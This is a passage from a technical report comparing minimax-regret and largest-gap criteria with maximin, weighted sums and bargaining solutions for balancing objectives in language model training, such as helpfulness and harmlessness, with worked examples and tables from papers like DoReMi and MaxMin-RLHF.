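$$\min_{w} \; \max_{i} \; \big[ R_i(w) - R_i^* \big],$$

where $w$ stands for the model's parameters and $R_i^*$ is the lowest attainable risk on distribution $i$. They read $R_i^*$ as the intrinsic difficulty of the distribution. One of their motivating cases is a single classifier that predicts disease at several hospitals with different patients. If the records of one hospital are very noisy, its risk is the highest whatever the classifier does, and a worst-case rule effectively overlooks the other hospitals.

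Their algorithm has to estimate the $R_i^*$ as it runs, but its error after $t$ rounds, with one sample from each distribution per round, is still of order $\sqrt{(\log m)/t}$ up to logarithmic factors, close to the best possible rate. In a second version, which handles unequal amounts of data, the excess risk on distribution $i$ falls at a rate of $(\log m)/\sqrt{n_i}$ under suitable conditions, where $n_i$ is the number of samples from it, so a hospital with few records does not slow the rate for the others. The proofs assume that the risks are convex in the parameters, which is false for neural networks.

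### Tasks that nobody can solve

The extreme case of a low ceiling is an objective on which every solution does equally badly. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an agent learns to find its way through mazes designed by an adversary. If the adversary aims to minimise the agent's reward, it can wall off the goal, so the agent fails every time and learns nothing.

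Dennis and colleagues added a second agent, the antagonist, and rewarded the adversary for the difference between the two agents' rewards. In an unsolvable maze both agents score zero, so the adversary gains nothing from building one. Its reward is highest for mazes that the antagonist can solve but the first agent cannot yet. The antagonist's reward stands in for the best attainable reward, so the difference estimates regret. Agents trained this way did better in unfamiliar mazes than agents trained against the reward-minimising adversary.

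The paper also proves that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided such a policy exists and every reward counts clearly as a success or a failure. This means that rewards within each class must differ by less than the distance between the classes. Maximin does not guarantee this result. If the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, a single maze with a walled-off goal gives every policy a lowest score of 0, so maximin ranks an expert no higher than an agent that stands still.

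### Excess loss in pretraining data

A developer who trains a language model must decide how much text to take from each domain, such as web pages, books and code. Raw loss is a poor guide to this choice. If one domain were full of random serial numbers, its loss would stay high however long the model trained, so a worst-case rule would keep adding serial numbers to the mixture.

*DoReMi* (2023) uses excess loss instead. It first trains a reference model on an initial mixture of domains, then trains a second model, the proxy, on equal shares of every domain. At each step it subtracts the reference model's loss on each token from the proxy's loss and sets any negative result to zero. It averages these differences within each domain and shifts weight towards the domains with high averages. The resulting weights set the mixture for pretraining. Both models would do equally badly on the serial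 numbers, so that domain would get little weight.

The excess loss in *DoReMi* only roughly measures the gap. The reference model is trained on a mixture of domains, so its loss on any one domain may be far from the best attainable. If it is poor at code, the excess loss on code will look small even though much remains to be learned. An iterated version uses the domain weights from one round to train the reference model for the next, but that model is still trained on a mixture. Setting negative differences to zero, which the underlying optimiser requires, distorts the measure further. If the proxy model beats the reference model on half the tokens in a domain and trails by the same amount on the other half, it counts as behind on that domain even though the two models have the same average loss.

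### Groups of people in place of objectives

The best-known use of the raw-score rule in language model training concerns people who disagree. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start from the observation that ordinary RLHF fits a single reward model to everyone's judgements, which averages the preferences of different groups. To measure the harm to group $u$, they define an alignment gap:

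$$F_u(\pi_u^*) - F_u(\pi),$$

where $F_u$ is the group's average reward minus the KL penalty, $\pi$ is the policy from single-reward training and $\pi_u^*$ is the policy that training for this group alone would produce. They prove a lower bound on this gap. The bound rises as the group's share of the data falls and as its preferences become more distinctive.

The alignment gap is the gap of this report's criterion, with a group's reward as the objective. The remedy in the paper drops it, however, and maximises the lowest raw reward:

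$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}[r_u] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Chakraborty and colleagues take this form from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, under which society should maximise the utility of its worst-off member. Their method first assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's choices, refits each reward model on its own users, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Then, at each training step, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy in that group's favour.

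In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the preference data favoured film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% favoured short ones. Single-reward training produced positive but long-winded reviews, while the maximin policy produced reviews that were both positive and short. A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and three pairs of groups with opposing preferences. GPT-4 simulated the annotators. The table gives each policy's percentage win rate against the untuned model, as judged by GPT-4. The ratios compare the number of users from each group who supplied data for the single reward model.

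| Training | Pair 1, A / B | Pair 2, A / B | Pair 3, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

The contrast with the 10:1 models is large for the minority group B, but the 1:1 row is the fairer comparison because the maximin runs used rewards learned from evenly split users. There the advantage is 8 points for one group and between 0.8 and 3 points for the other five. The test used only 50 prompts, which is too few to draw strong conclusions from differences that small. The experiment also changed two things at once, because the maximin policy had both a separate reward model for each group and a different rule for combining them. Training a policy on the plain average of the two reward models would have helped to separate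 the effects.

Using each group's gap instead of its raw score would change which group the algorithm helps. Suppose group A's reward could reach 8 and group B's could reach 3, and the current policy scores 4 for A and 2.9 for B. The raw-score rule keeps helping B because its score is lower, though B can gain at most 0.1. The gap rule helps A instead, which is 4 points below its maximum. B's low maximum might not even reflect anything about its members, because the zero of each group's reward scale is arbitrary. Measuring the gap requires an extra training run for each group to find its maximum reward.

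Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, noticed the trouble with raw scores. If one reward is lower than the others for every response, they point out, the maximin policy depends largely on that reward and neglects the rest. They therefore replace each reward $r_k$ with

$$r_k(q,y) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}} \exp\!\big( r_k(q,y)/\beta \big).$$

Wang and colleagues introduce this as a normalisation, but it does more than put the rewards on a shared footing. The subtracted term is exactly the highest KL-penalised reward that any policy can reach on prompt $q$. Maximising the lowest normalised value, with the KL penalty included, is therefore the same as minimising the largest gap. The gap also takes a simple form. If $\pi_k$ is the best policy for reward $k$ alone, then

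$$F_k(\pi_k) - F_k(\pi) = \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k),$$

averaged over prompts. So the largest-gap policy is the one whose greatest divergence from any of the specialist policies is smallest. Wang and colleagues show that it is a weighted geometric mean of the specialists.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen 2.5-7B with three objectives: helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With $\beta = 0.5$, its lowest win rate against the reference model was 53.1%, compared with 46.1% for MaxMin-RLHF. With $\beta = 0.1$, the figures were 46.3% and 44.6%, so both policies lost to the reference model on helpfulness. These results do not isolate the effect of measuring the gap, because the MaxMin-RLHF baseline used reinforcement learning on publicly available reward models, which Wang and colleagues had standardised by mean and spread, while their method combined policies trained with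 DPO.

### What a regret rule gives up

The case against measuring gaps is that a one-point shortfall counts the same in a good situation as in a disastrous one. Suppose plan N costs 10 in a bad year and 6 in a good year, while plan R costs 11 and 2. N's regrets are 0 and 4 and R's are 1 and 0, so R is the minimax regret choice. But anyone who would go bankrupt at a cost of 11 should pick N.

Minimising the largest gap unavoidably gives up some worst-case score, because maximin by definition has the best one. On computer-generated problems, *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) found that minimax-regret solutions had lower worst-case regret than maximin solutions, but also had lower worst-case utility and took more computation.

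Kurtz and van Parys raise a more serious objection by showing that a regret rule can give less protection in the worst case than a decision that trusts the forecast and ignores uncertainty. Their example is choosing where to put a hub that serves customers whose locations are uncertain. The cost is the average squared distance from hub to customer, which equals the squared distance from the hub to the customers' mean location plus the variance of their locations. The hub's position doesn't affect the variance, so the variance cancels out of the regret, leaving only the squared distance to the mean.

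That does harm here, although it looks like the noise removal that Agarwal and Zhang wanted. Widely scattered customers are expensive to serve, yet the regret rule gives those scenarios no more weight than ones in which the customers sit close together. If customers could be anywhere, the rule puts the hub exactly where the forecast alone would put it, so it adds no protection. In the bounded instance that Kurtz and van Parys computed, the regret-optimal hub was worse than the forecast-based hub when the forecast was right, and also in the worst case at every level of forecast error they considered.

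Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025) defend the regret rule in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, whose current text replies to Kurtz and van Parys. They argue that whether the rule makes a decision bolder or more cautious should depend on how the possible gains compare with the possible losses. In their example, a newsvendor buys papers at 0.10 and sells them at 2.00, with demand forecast at about 100. The three rules below use the same set of demand distributions around the forecast.

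| What the rule optimises | Papers ordered | Worst-case expected profit | Best-case expected profit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit under the forecast | 116.60 | 167.36 | 206.07 | 6.04 |
| Worst-case profit | 111.54 | 167.57 | 204.53 | 8.79 |
| Regret | 125.48 | 166.55 | 206.39 | 3.07 |

Missed sales cost much more than unsold papers here, so the regret rule leads to a larger order. Its worst-case profit is about 1 unit, or 0.6%, lower than the worst-case rule's, but its largest regret is 3.07 instead of 8.79. Most newsvendors would accept that trade. The table also supports the criticism, though, because the regret rule has a lower worst-case profit than the plain forecast. Fiechtner and Blanchet find that the regret rule can lead to cautious orders instead when papers are expensive relative to their selling price.

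Both papers find that the regret rule can give the same answer as the forecast alone, but they interpret this differently. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that this happens for a broad class of quadratic losses, however much uncertainty the rule allows for, and take it as a sign that one can safely rely on the forecast in such cases. Kurtz and van Parys find the same behaviour in the hub problem and regard it as a failure to protect. They still measure gaps rather than raw costs. For each level of forecast error, they compare a decision's worst-case cost with the lowest worst-case cost that any decision could achieve at that level, and they limit the largest such difference. In its simplest version, this is the largest-gap criterion with one objective for each level of error.

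The benchmark can mislead in another way. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three models and two distributions, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny positive number.

| Model | Risk on first | Risk on second | Highest risk | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| $f_2$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| $f_3$ | $0.5 + \epsilon$ | 0.4 | $0.5 + \epsilon$ | $0.5 + \epsilon$ |

Minimax regret picks $f_2$, which saves $\epsilon$ on the first distribution and loses 0.5 on the second. Maximin, the worst-case rule, picks $f_3$, and Agarwal and Zhang concede that this is arguably the right choice. The rules disagree because $f_1$ sets a benchmark of 0 on the first distribution, which it achieves by failing completely on the second. Without $f_1$, the benchmark would rise to 0.5, the highest regrets of $f_2$ and $f_3$ would be 0.5 and $\epsilon$, and minimax regret would also pick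 $f_3$. A model that neither rule would choose can therefore change which of the others minimax regret picks. Maximin does not have this defect, because removing an option it rejects never changes its choice. In language model training, a policy that refuses every request could have the same effect as $f_1$ by setting a harmlessness benchmark that no useful model can approach.

### When the raw level matters more

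The worst-case objection is weaker for conflicting objectives than for uncertain scenarios, because a user of E gets both of its scores together. Calling E less protective than D assumes that 50 on helpfulness is worse than 62 on harmlessness, but the two reward scales have arbitrary zeros, so their scores can't be compared in this way.

Raw scores can be compared across groups on some scales. If each group's score is its rate of correct diagnoses, zero and one hundred percent mean the same for every group. An egalitarian may want to help the group with the lowest rate first, even if its rate can improve only slightly and slowly, because its members are the worst off. Measuring by gaps would treat that group as well served once it reached its best attainable rate, however low that rate was.

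The raw score also matters when an objective has a minimum acceptable level. Suppose a team's training data is poor, so the best harmlessness score it can reach is 40, and its model scores 38. The gap is only 2, but if the product needs at least 70 to be safe, the team should release nothing. The gap compares a model's score with the best attainable score, so it can be small even when every attainable score is too low. The minimum therefore has to be set as a separate constraint on the raw score.

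A floor of 70 on harmlessness rules out D and leaves E, while a floor of 55 on helpfulness rules out E and leaves D. A floor on one objective can also lower the best attainable score on another. If the model that reached 60 on helpfulness scores below 70 on harmlessness, the team can't release it and should measure the helpfulness gap from the most helpful model that meets the floor.

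## Why should the largest gap alone decide?

Even after a floor has removed the unacceptable options, the largest-gap criterion compares the remaining options only by their largest gaps. With ten objectives, this leaves out each option's other nine gaps, and anyone defending the criterion has to explain why those nine shouldn't count.

### When nobody knows the weights

A weighted sum needs weights, and a developer may have no good way of choosing them. Minimising the largest gap protects against the worst choice, because the largest gap equals the highest weighted average of the gaps that any weights could give, as in the game between policy and weights.

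Suppose the developer believes that some weighted sum of scores is right but doesn't know which. For non-negative weights $u$ that add up to 1, the loss from choosing $x$ is the best available weighted score minus the weighted score of $x$. No solution can have a weighted score above $\sum_i u_i f_i^*$, so the loss is at most $\sum_i u_i g_i(x)$, which is at most the largest gap. If all the weight is on one objective, the loss equals the gap on that objective. The largest gap is therefore the most that $x$ can lose under any weights. Minimising it is Savage's minimax regret, with unknown weights in place of an unknown state of the world.

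In the running example, where A scored (90, 50), B scored (68, 68) and C scored (50, 90), a developer who picks B loses at most 22 points, while one who picks A or C could lose 40.

But B loses 22 points only if the developer cares about just one objective. No developer does, and most have some view about priorities. If the true weight on helpfulness is between 0.4 and 0.6, B can lose at most 6 points, compared with 8 for A or C, so B is still the safest choice. If the range narrows to 0.48 to 0.52, B can lose 2.8 points and the others only 1.6. B ties with the others when the range is 0.45 to 0.55. Some developers are sure that harmlessness matters more, and put the weight on helpfulness between 0.2 and 0.4. C is the best model throughout that range, so they have no reason to hedge by choosing B, which would lose between 6 and 14 points.

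A natural reply is to apply the worst-case reasoning only to plausible weights. The developer then has to defend the ends of a range, which is easier than defending a single number. "Harmlessness comes first when the two conflict" is a real priority, but it doesn't determine how many points of helpfulness one point of harmlessness is worth. A model with millions of users also serves people whose priorities differ from the developer's. Not knowing the right weights is a fair reason to consider a wide range of them, but rarely a reason to consider them all.

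*A Theory of Rational Choice under Ignorance* proposes a rule for a similar problem, in which the decision-maker can't settle on one probability distribution. The rule treats the most extreme acceptable distributions as players in a bargaining game and picks the agreement they would reach. If we apply this rule to weights and are totally ignorant about which weights are right, the players are the weightings that put all the weight on a single objective, so the bargain is between the objectives.

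### Fairness as a bargain

In the bargaining problem that John Nash posed in 1950, two players must agree on one option from a set, and if they fail they both receive a fallback known as the disagreement point. For objectives, the fallback is a starting point $d$, such as the scores of the model before this stage of training. The share of the attainable gain that solution $x$ achieves on objective $i$ is

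$$r_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x) - d_i}{f_i^* - d_i} = 1 - \frac{g_i(x)}{f_i^* - d_i}.$$

Maximising the lowest share is therefore the same as minimising the largest weighted gap, with weights $w_i = 1/(f_i^* - d_i)$. When the set of options is convex and there are two players, the result is the solution that Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed in 1975. It gives both players the same share and makes that share as large as possible. Four axioms single it out:

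- Pareto optimality: no other option dominates the agreement.
- Symmetry: if the players swap positions, their results swap too.
- Scale invariance: adding a constant to a player's scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change the agreement.
- Individual monotonicity: if new options appear and the other player's best attainable value stays the same, a player never ends up worse off.

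Nash's own solution maximises the product of the two players' gains over the starting point. It satisfies the first three axioms but not the fourth. Suppose existing policies can gain (40, 0), (30, 30) or (0, 40) points on helpfulness and harmlessness over the starting model, or any mixture of these. Both solutions pick (30, 30). A new training method then adds a policy that gains (40, 28). Nash's solution moves to that policy, because $40 \times 28 = 1120$ is more than $30 \times 30 = 900$. Harmlessness therefore loses 2 points, although the only change was an extra option. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to about (30.8, 30.8), so both objectives gain.

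Machine learning researchers have applied this theory to groups of people. In *Maximin Relative Improvement*, Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) predicted the incomes of workers in North Dakota from their age, using one linear model for white and non-white workers. Compared with always predicting the average, using age could reduce the error about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimising the largest unscaled gap achieved 82% of the attainable improvement for non-white workers and −74% for white workers, whose predictions were worse than if the model had always predicted the average. Maximising the lowest share of the attainable improvement achieved 57% for each group. If the starting model is among the options, maximising the lowest share can't make any group worse off than under that model, because keeping it guarantees a lowest share of zero. Minimising the largest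 unscaled gap doesn't guarantee this. In bargaining theory, the unscaled rule corresponds to Chun's equal-loss solution, which *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) describes as placing both players equally far from their ideal outcomes.

Individual monotonicity owes much of its appeal to the fact that it protects someone who would otherwise lose out, such as a worker whom a model serves badly. In the example with the new training method, Nash's solution gave up 2 points of harmlessness for 10 of helpfulness. If each score belonged to a different person, the one who lost 2 points could reasonably ask why better options had left them worse off. If both scores describe the same product, the loss doesn't belong to a particular person, and many developers would take the trade.

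The starting point raises a similar problem. Suppose the options are A, C and all their mixtures. From a starting model that scores (50, 50), the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is (70, 70). From one that scores (60, 20), it is (78, 62), which gives each objective 60% of its possible gain (18 of 30 points and 42 of 70). When people bargain, a better fallback gives a person more power, but a model's higher starting score on one objective may reflect only what the pretraining data contained.

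Even between people, a good bargain need not be fair. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, point out that Nash's solution can lead to an unfair outcome if the starting point is unfair. They also object to the scale-invariance axiom, on which both solutions rely, because it arguably rules out the comparisons of welfare needed to judge fairness. If multiplying a player's gains by a hundred makes no difference, the rule can't take account of who is badly off.

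One can apply the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to objectives without claiming that they have rights. In *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization*, Binois, Picheny and colleagues (2019) assign each objective to a "virtual agent". With many objectives, the Pareto front becomes too large to explore, so they use the bargain to find a central point on it. They say that this assumes the objectives are equally important and that the solution would otherwise be useless. A user can still express some preferences by setting the starting point to the worst acceptable value for each objective.

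The analogy with people is strongest when the objectives represent actual people. Helpfulness partly represents the user who asks a question, and harmlessness partly represents others whom the answer could hurt. Those people have claims, though an average reward only roughly measures what happens to any of them. For a pair such as accuracy and running time, the case for a balanced result must rest on the decision-maker's own preferences.

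### A promise that is easy to check

A balanced result also gives a simple guarantee that no objective is more than $t$ below its best attainable value. An auditor can check this by comparing each score with its benchmark, and can see which objective is responsible for any failure. Bounding the average gap guarantees much less. If the average gap over ten objectives is 5 points, one of those gaps could be 50, whereas if the largest gap is 5, every weighted average of the gaps is at most 5.

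Decisions under uncertainty have a guarantee of the same form. Kurtz and van Parys note that, in every scenario considered, the regret-optimal decision costs at most the minimax regret more than the best decision in hindsight.

There is some evidence that people want results like this. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) gives an illustrative example with two driving policies, one tuned for comfort and the other for speed. In a direct comparison, 60% of people prefer the comfortable policy, yet a majority prefers an even random mixture of the two to either one alone. This couldn't happen if the appeal of a mixture were the average of the appeal of its parts. People may prefer the mixture because it does acceptably on both criteria.

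Bhatia and colleagues therefore ask people to compare policies on each criterion separately. The designer specifies a target set of acceptable results, for example that at least 40% of people should favour the policy on comfort and at least 40% on speed. The method picks the policy whose results, against the least favourable competitor, come closest to the target set. If distance means the largest shortfall on any criterion, this is close to minimising the largest gap, with chosen targets in place of best attainable values. In their user study on autonomous driving, people preferred the policies found this way to those found from overall preferences alone. The study supports giving extra weight to the criteria on which a policy does badly, but it doesn't show that the worst criterion should decide alone, since many other non-linear rules would also favour balanced policies.

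The guarantee has the same limitation. A developer who needs every gap to stay below 25 can impose that as a constraint, then choose the model with the best average among those that satisfy it. Minimising the largest gap is useful for finding the strongest possible guarantee. But a guarantee that is already strong enough for its purpose gives no reason to sacrifice everything else to make it slightly stronger.

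### One point on the worst objective

Suppose one model has gaps of (10, 10, 10) on three objectives and another has gaps of (11, 0, 0). The criterion picks the first model because its largest gap is one point smaller, even though it is 10 points worse on each of the other two objectives. Few developers would want that, unless the eleventh point crossed some important threshold.

Yu and Leitmann defined distances $R_p$ that range from the sum of the gaps at $p = 1$ to the largest gap at $p = \infty$, so values of $p$ in between offer a compromise.

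| $p$ | Distance for (10, 10, 10) | Distance for (11, 0, 0) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 11 | (11, 0, 0) |
| 2 | 17.3 | 11 | (11, 0, 0) |
| 10 | 11.2 | 11 | (11, 0, 0) |
| 12 | 10.96 | 11 | (10, 10, 10) |
| ∞ | 10 | 11 | (10, 10, 10) |

The distance for the first model is $10 \times 3^{1/p}$, which falls below 11 once $p$ passes about 11.5. The value of $p$ also determines how much priority larger gaps get. Narrowing gap $g_i$ by a fraction of a point reduces the distance $(g_i/g_j)^{p-1}$ times as much as narrowing gap $g_j$ by the same amount. If one gap is twice as large as another, this ratio is 2 at $p = 2$ and 2,048 at $p = 12$. A moderate $p$ therefore gives the larger gap priority without almost ignoring the smaller one. Any finite $p$ with positive weights also avoids dominated solutions, since an improvement on any objective reduces the distance.

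It is hard to know which value of $p$ suits a given situation. Chen and Hooker make the same complaint about $\alpha$-fairness, a similar family of rules that works on utilities. The rule maximises the sum of utilities at $\alpha = 0$ and Nash's product at $\alpha = 1$, and it approaches maximin as $\alpha$ grows. The number $\alpha$ has no obvious meaning outside the formula.

They prefer a parameter $\Delta$ that Hooker and Williams introduced in 2012, which is in the same units as the utilities. Anyone within $\Delta$ of the worst-off person counts as equally badly off, and everyone else's utility is added up as usual. Applied to gaps, the quantity to minimise is

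$$t\,G + \sum_{\text{others}} g_i - (t-1)\Delta,$$

where $G$ is the largest gap, $t$ is the number of gaps within $\Delta$ of it (including itself), and the last term prevents jumps. At $\Delta = 5$, the model with gaps of (10, 10, 10) comes to $30 - 10 = 20$ and the other to 11, so the second wins. The choice changes only when $\Delta$ exceeds 9.5. A developer can discuss whether a difference of 5 points is large enough to matter much more easily than whether $p$ should be 6 or 12.

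Within the group near the bottom, this formula still depends only on the worst value. Chen and Hooker correct this with a sequence of optimisations that determines the worst-off person's utility, then the second-worst, and so on, until the next person falls outside the group. On problems in healthcare and disaster planning, the sequence took at most 18 seconds for each value of $\Delta$.

### A gap that no useful model can close

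The criterion can also fail to distinguish good solutions from bad ones. Suppose a model that refuses everything scores 100 on harmlessness, and no model that answers questions scores above 70. Every model that answers questions then has a harmlessness gap of at least 30. If the objectives are harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty, a model with gaps of (30, 30, 30) ties with one that has gaps of (30, 0, 0). Changes in helpfulness or honesty don't affect the largest gap unless one of their gaps exceeds 30.

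The simplest repair is to compare the second-largest gaps when the largest ones tie, then the third-largest, and so on. Researchers call this a lexicographic rule because it compares lists of gaps the way a dictionary orders words. Here it picks (30, 0, 0). It also always picks a Pareto optimal solution, which the plain criterion may not.

With three or more players, bargaining theory needs this refinement. Han and colleagues cite Roth's 1979 proof that no solution can then satisfy all four Kalai–Smorodinsky axioms. *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) gives an example in which the outcome that equalises three agents' relative gains gives each a utility of one half, although another outcome dominates this one. Imai showed in 1983 that the lexicographic version restores Pareto optimality. His axioms include a weaker form of monotonicity,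 under which a player does not lose when new options leave the other players' possibilities unchanged.

However, the lexicographic rule helps only when the largest gaps are tied, and estimated rewards almost never tie exactly. It would still rank gaps of (29.9, 29.9, 29.9) above (30, 0, 0). Treating gaps within one point of each other as tied can make the comparisons circular. If three models have gaps of (10, 2), (10.8, 1) and (11.6, 0), the second beats the first and the third beats the second, because their largest gaps count as tied and their smaller gaps decide. But the first beats the third, whose largest gap is 1.6 points bigger. Rounding every gap to a fixed grid avoids this circularity, but a tiny change in a gap can then move it to a different grid value and change the ranking.

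Chen and Hooker describe a more extreme case for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, in which one player can gain only if the others gain nothing. Suppose one model improves two objectives by 40 points each and leaves the third at its starting value, while another improves only the third, by 40 points. If the only other option is the starting model, and every objective must receive the same share of its possible gain, all three objectives stay at the start. The largest-gap criterion does slightly better, since it ranks the three options equally and its lexicographic version selects the first model. If the developer can mix the two models, an even mixture gives each objective half of its possible gain. The criterion then selects this mixture, which gains 60 points in total, over the first model, which gains 80. Randomising therefore lets every objective improve, but one objective that conflicts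 with the others still limits their gains.

### Options that nobody chooses

The earlier example of three models and two data distributions showed that a losing option can still affect which option wins. The same happens with conflicting objectives. Suppose a team is choosing between models P and Q, then trains a third, R.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Largest gap without R | Largest gap with R |
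|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 60 | 18 | 20 |
| Q | 65 | 78 | 15 | 35 |
| R | 100 | 10 | – | 68 |

Without R, the ideal point is (80, 78). P falls 18 points short on harmlessness and Q falls 15 short on helpfulness, so the criterion picks Q. Adding R raises the best helpfulness score to 100, which increases the helpfulness gap to 35 for Q and 20 for P. The criterion now picks P, even though P's and Q's scores are unchanged and R itself is far from being chosen.

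The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection to minimax regret in 1954. Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, quotes his view that "the presence of an undesirable strategy" should not influence the choice among the others. The underlying axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that someone who would reject an option from a small set should also reject it from any larger set that contains the small one. Choosing P violates this axiom here. A weighted sum never violates it, and neither does Nash's solution when the starting point is fixed. With a start at (0, 0), the products of the scores are 4,800 for P, 5,070 for Q and 1,000 for R, so Q wins with or without R.

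Manski is not persuaded by Chernoff. He argues that a decision-maker faces one actual set of options and wants to do well in it, so consistency with choices from imaginary sets has no value in itself. He also notes that Chernoff gave no argument that minimax regret leads to worse outcomes. Manski concedes that the rule's benchmarks may come from different actions. In the example, the benchmarks (100, 78) combine R's helpfulness with Q's harmlessness.

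Other defenders hold that a compromise should depend on what was possible. Nehring, an economist at the University of California, Davis, argues that robust choice inherently depends on context and can legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. *A Theory of Rational Choice under Ignorance* takes the same position and treats the best option as a compromise, which need not win every pairwise comparison. On this view, R matters because Q's helpfulness score of 65 was 15 points below the best achieved before R existed and is now 35 below, which gives whoever speaks for helpfulness a stronger complaint.

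The reply is convincing when a new option reveals what a good model could do. It is weaker for R, which reaches 100 by giving up nearly all harmlessness. And if the actual set of options is all that matters, a team that prefers P can train R to shift the comparison in P's favour and then delete R. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, tried to repair the rule by iterating it. For decision problems that meet certain conditions, the iterated version satisfies eight properties that Nordbrock wanted from a rational criterion and that none of the common criteria satisfy. Counterexamples show that those conditions can't be dropped.

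Adding a rejected option can change the choice only if it moves the ideal point. For example, adding a model that scored (70, 50) would leave every existing gap unchanged, so Q would stay ahead of P. Imai's axioms for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution include this limited form of independence from rejected options, which applies when the starting point and the ideal point stay fixed.

In language model training, options like R usually set the ideal point, because each benchmark comes from a policy trained for one objective alone. If longer training makes the helpfulness policy more helpful and more reckless, the criterion may select a different model for release. To limit this effect, the developer can fix the ideal point before comparing candidates or, as before, take each benchmark only from models that meet a floor. With a floor of 40 on harmlessness, R no longer sets the helpfulness benchmark,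 and the criterion selects Q again.

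## How are gaps on different objectives made comparable?

Models P and Q from the last example scored (80, 60) and (65, 78) on helpfulness and harmlessness. Without model R, their largest gaps were 18 and 15, so Q won. If the team reports harmlessness on a scale from 0 to 50 instead of 0 to 100, the scores become (80, 30) and (65, 39). The largest gaps are then 9 and 15, so P wins, although neither model has changed. Weighting the gaps equally therefore favours the objective scored on the larger scale.

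A weighted sum has the same problem. With equal weights, P and Q have sums of 140 and 143 on the original scales, and 110 and 104 after the change. In this example, the choice between P and Q switches under both rules when a harmlessness point shrinks below 15/18 of its original size. Under either rule, somebody has to decide how many points on one objective count as much as one point on the other.

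### What a unit of reward measures

Reward models seem to offer a common unit, but it measures how reliably judges agree, and people can agree almost unanimously about something trivial. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of $d$ means that judges prefer the better response at odds of $e^d$ to 1, so a difference of one point always corresponds to a 73% preference. Suppose 99% of judges prefer a reply without a mild swear word to the same reply with one. The reward difference is $\ln 99$, or about 4.6. If 75% of judges prefer a correct explanation of a software bug to a vague one, the difference is only $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. Avoiding the swear word then counts about four times as much as explaining the bug correctly, which few users would accept.

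Many rewards lack even this interpretation, because they come from readability formulas, length limits or models that somebody else trained. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) notes that the scale of a neural reward model is often unclear and can vary from one input to another. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues that reward weights don't control trade-offs reliably, because rewards differ in scale, distribution and calibration.

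### Four ways to set the scale

All the usual normalisations amount to choosing the weights $w_i$ in $\max_i w_i g_i(x)$. They differ in where the weights come from.

**Dividing by a range.** The gap becomes a fraction of the distance between the best value and some bad reference value:

$$\frac{f_i^* - f_i(x)}{f_i^* - f_i^{\text{bad}}}.$$

*Divide and Conquer* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning with several objectives, takes the bad values from the nadir point, which lists the worst value of each objective on the Pareto front. This normalisation assumes that going from the bad value to the best is worth the same on every objective. If the front spans 2 points of helpfulness and 60 of harmlessness, losing 2 points of helpfulness counts as much as losing 60 of harmlessness. With only P and Q, the nadir point is (65, 60), and both models have a largest gap of 1. The same tie occurs whenever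 only two models are compared and neither dominates the other. A developer can instead use the starting model's scores as the bad values, which gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky shares. The lower the starting score on an objective, the less each point on it then counts.

**Dividing by the best value.** This is relative regret:

$$\frac{f_i^* - f_i(x)}{f_i^*}.$$

The relative gap treats a 10% shortfall as equally serious on every objective, which makes sense only if each objective has a meaningful zero. The share of programs that pass their tests has one, but the zero of a Bradley–Terry reward is arbitrary. Subtracting 50 from every helpfulness score would raise Q's relative gap from 19% to 50%, and P would win because its gap stays at 23%. If the best reward is negative, the relative gap has the wrong sign.

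**Standardising.** Subtract the observed mean $\mu_i$ from each score and divide by the observed standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The mean cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the gap becomes

$$\frac{f_i^* - f_i(x)}{\sigma_i}.$$

Measuring gaps in standard deviations assumes that a typical difference among the observed responses matters equally on every objective. During training, those responses come from the current model, so the relative weight of each objective depends on how the model currently behaves. For example, if half of the responses pass on a pass-or-fail reward, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the difference between passing and failing is 2 standard deviations. If 99% pass on another, the standard deviation is about 0.1, and the same difference is 10 standard deviations. A failure therefore counts five times as much on the second objective. That may be appropriate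 when failures are rare but dangerous, but it is hard to justify for a formatting rule.

Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences when the standard deviation is close to zero. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *ProMORNA* when they trained a generator of messenger RNA sequences on five objectives. They added a constant $\delta_i$ to each standard deviation, which shrinks an objective's standardised scores towards zero once its standard deviation is well below $\delta_i$. They also limited every standardised score to between −3 and 3.

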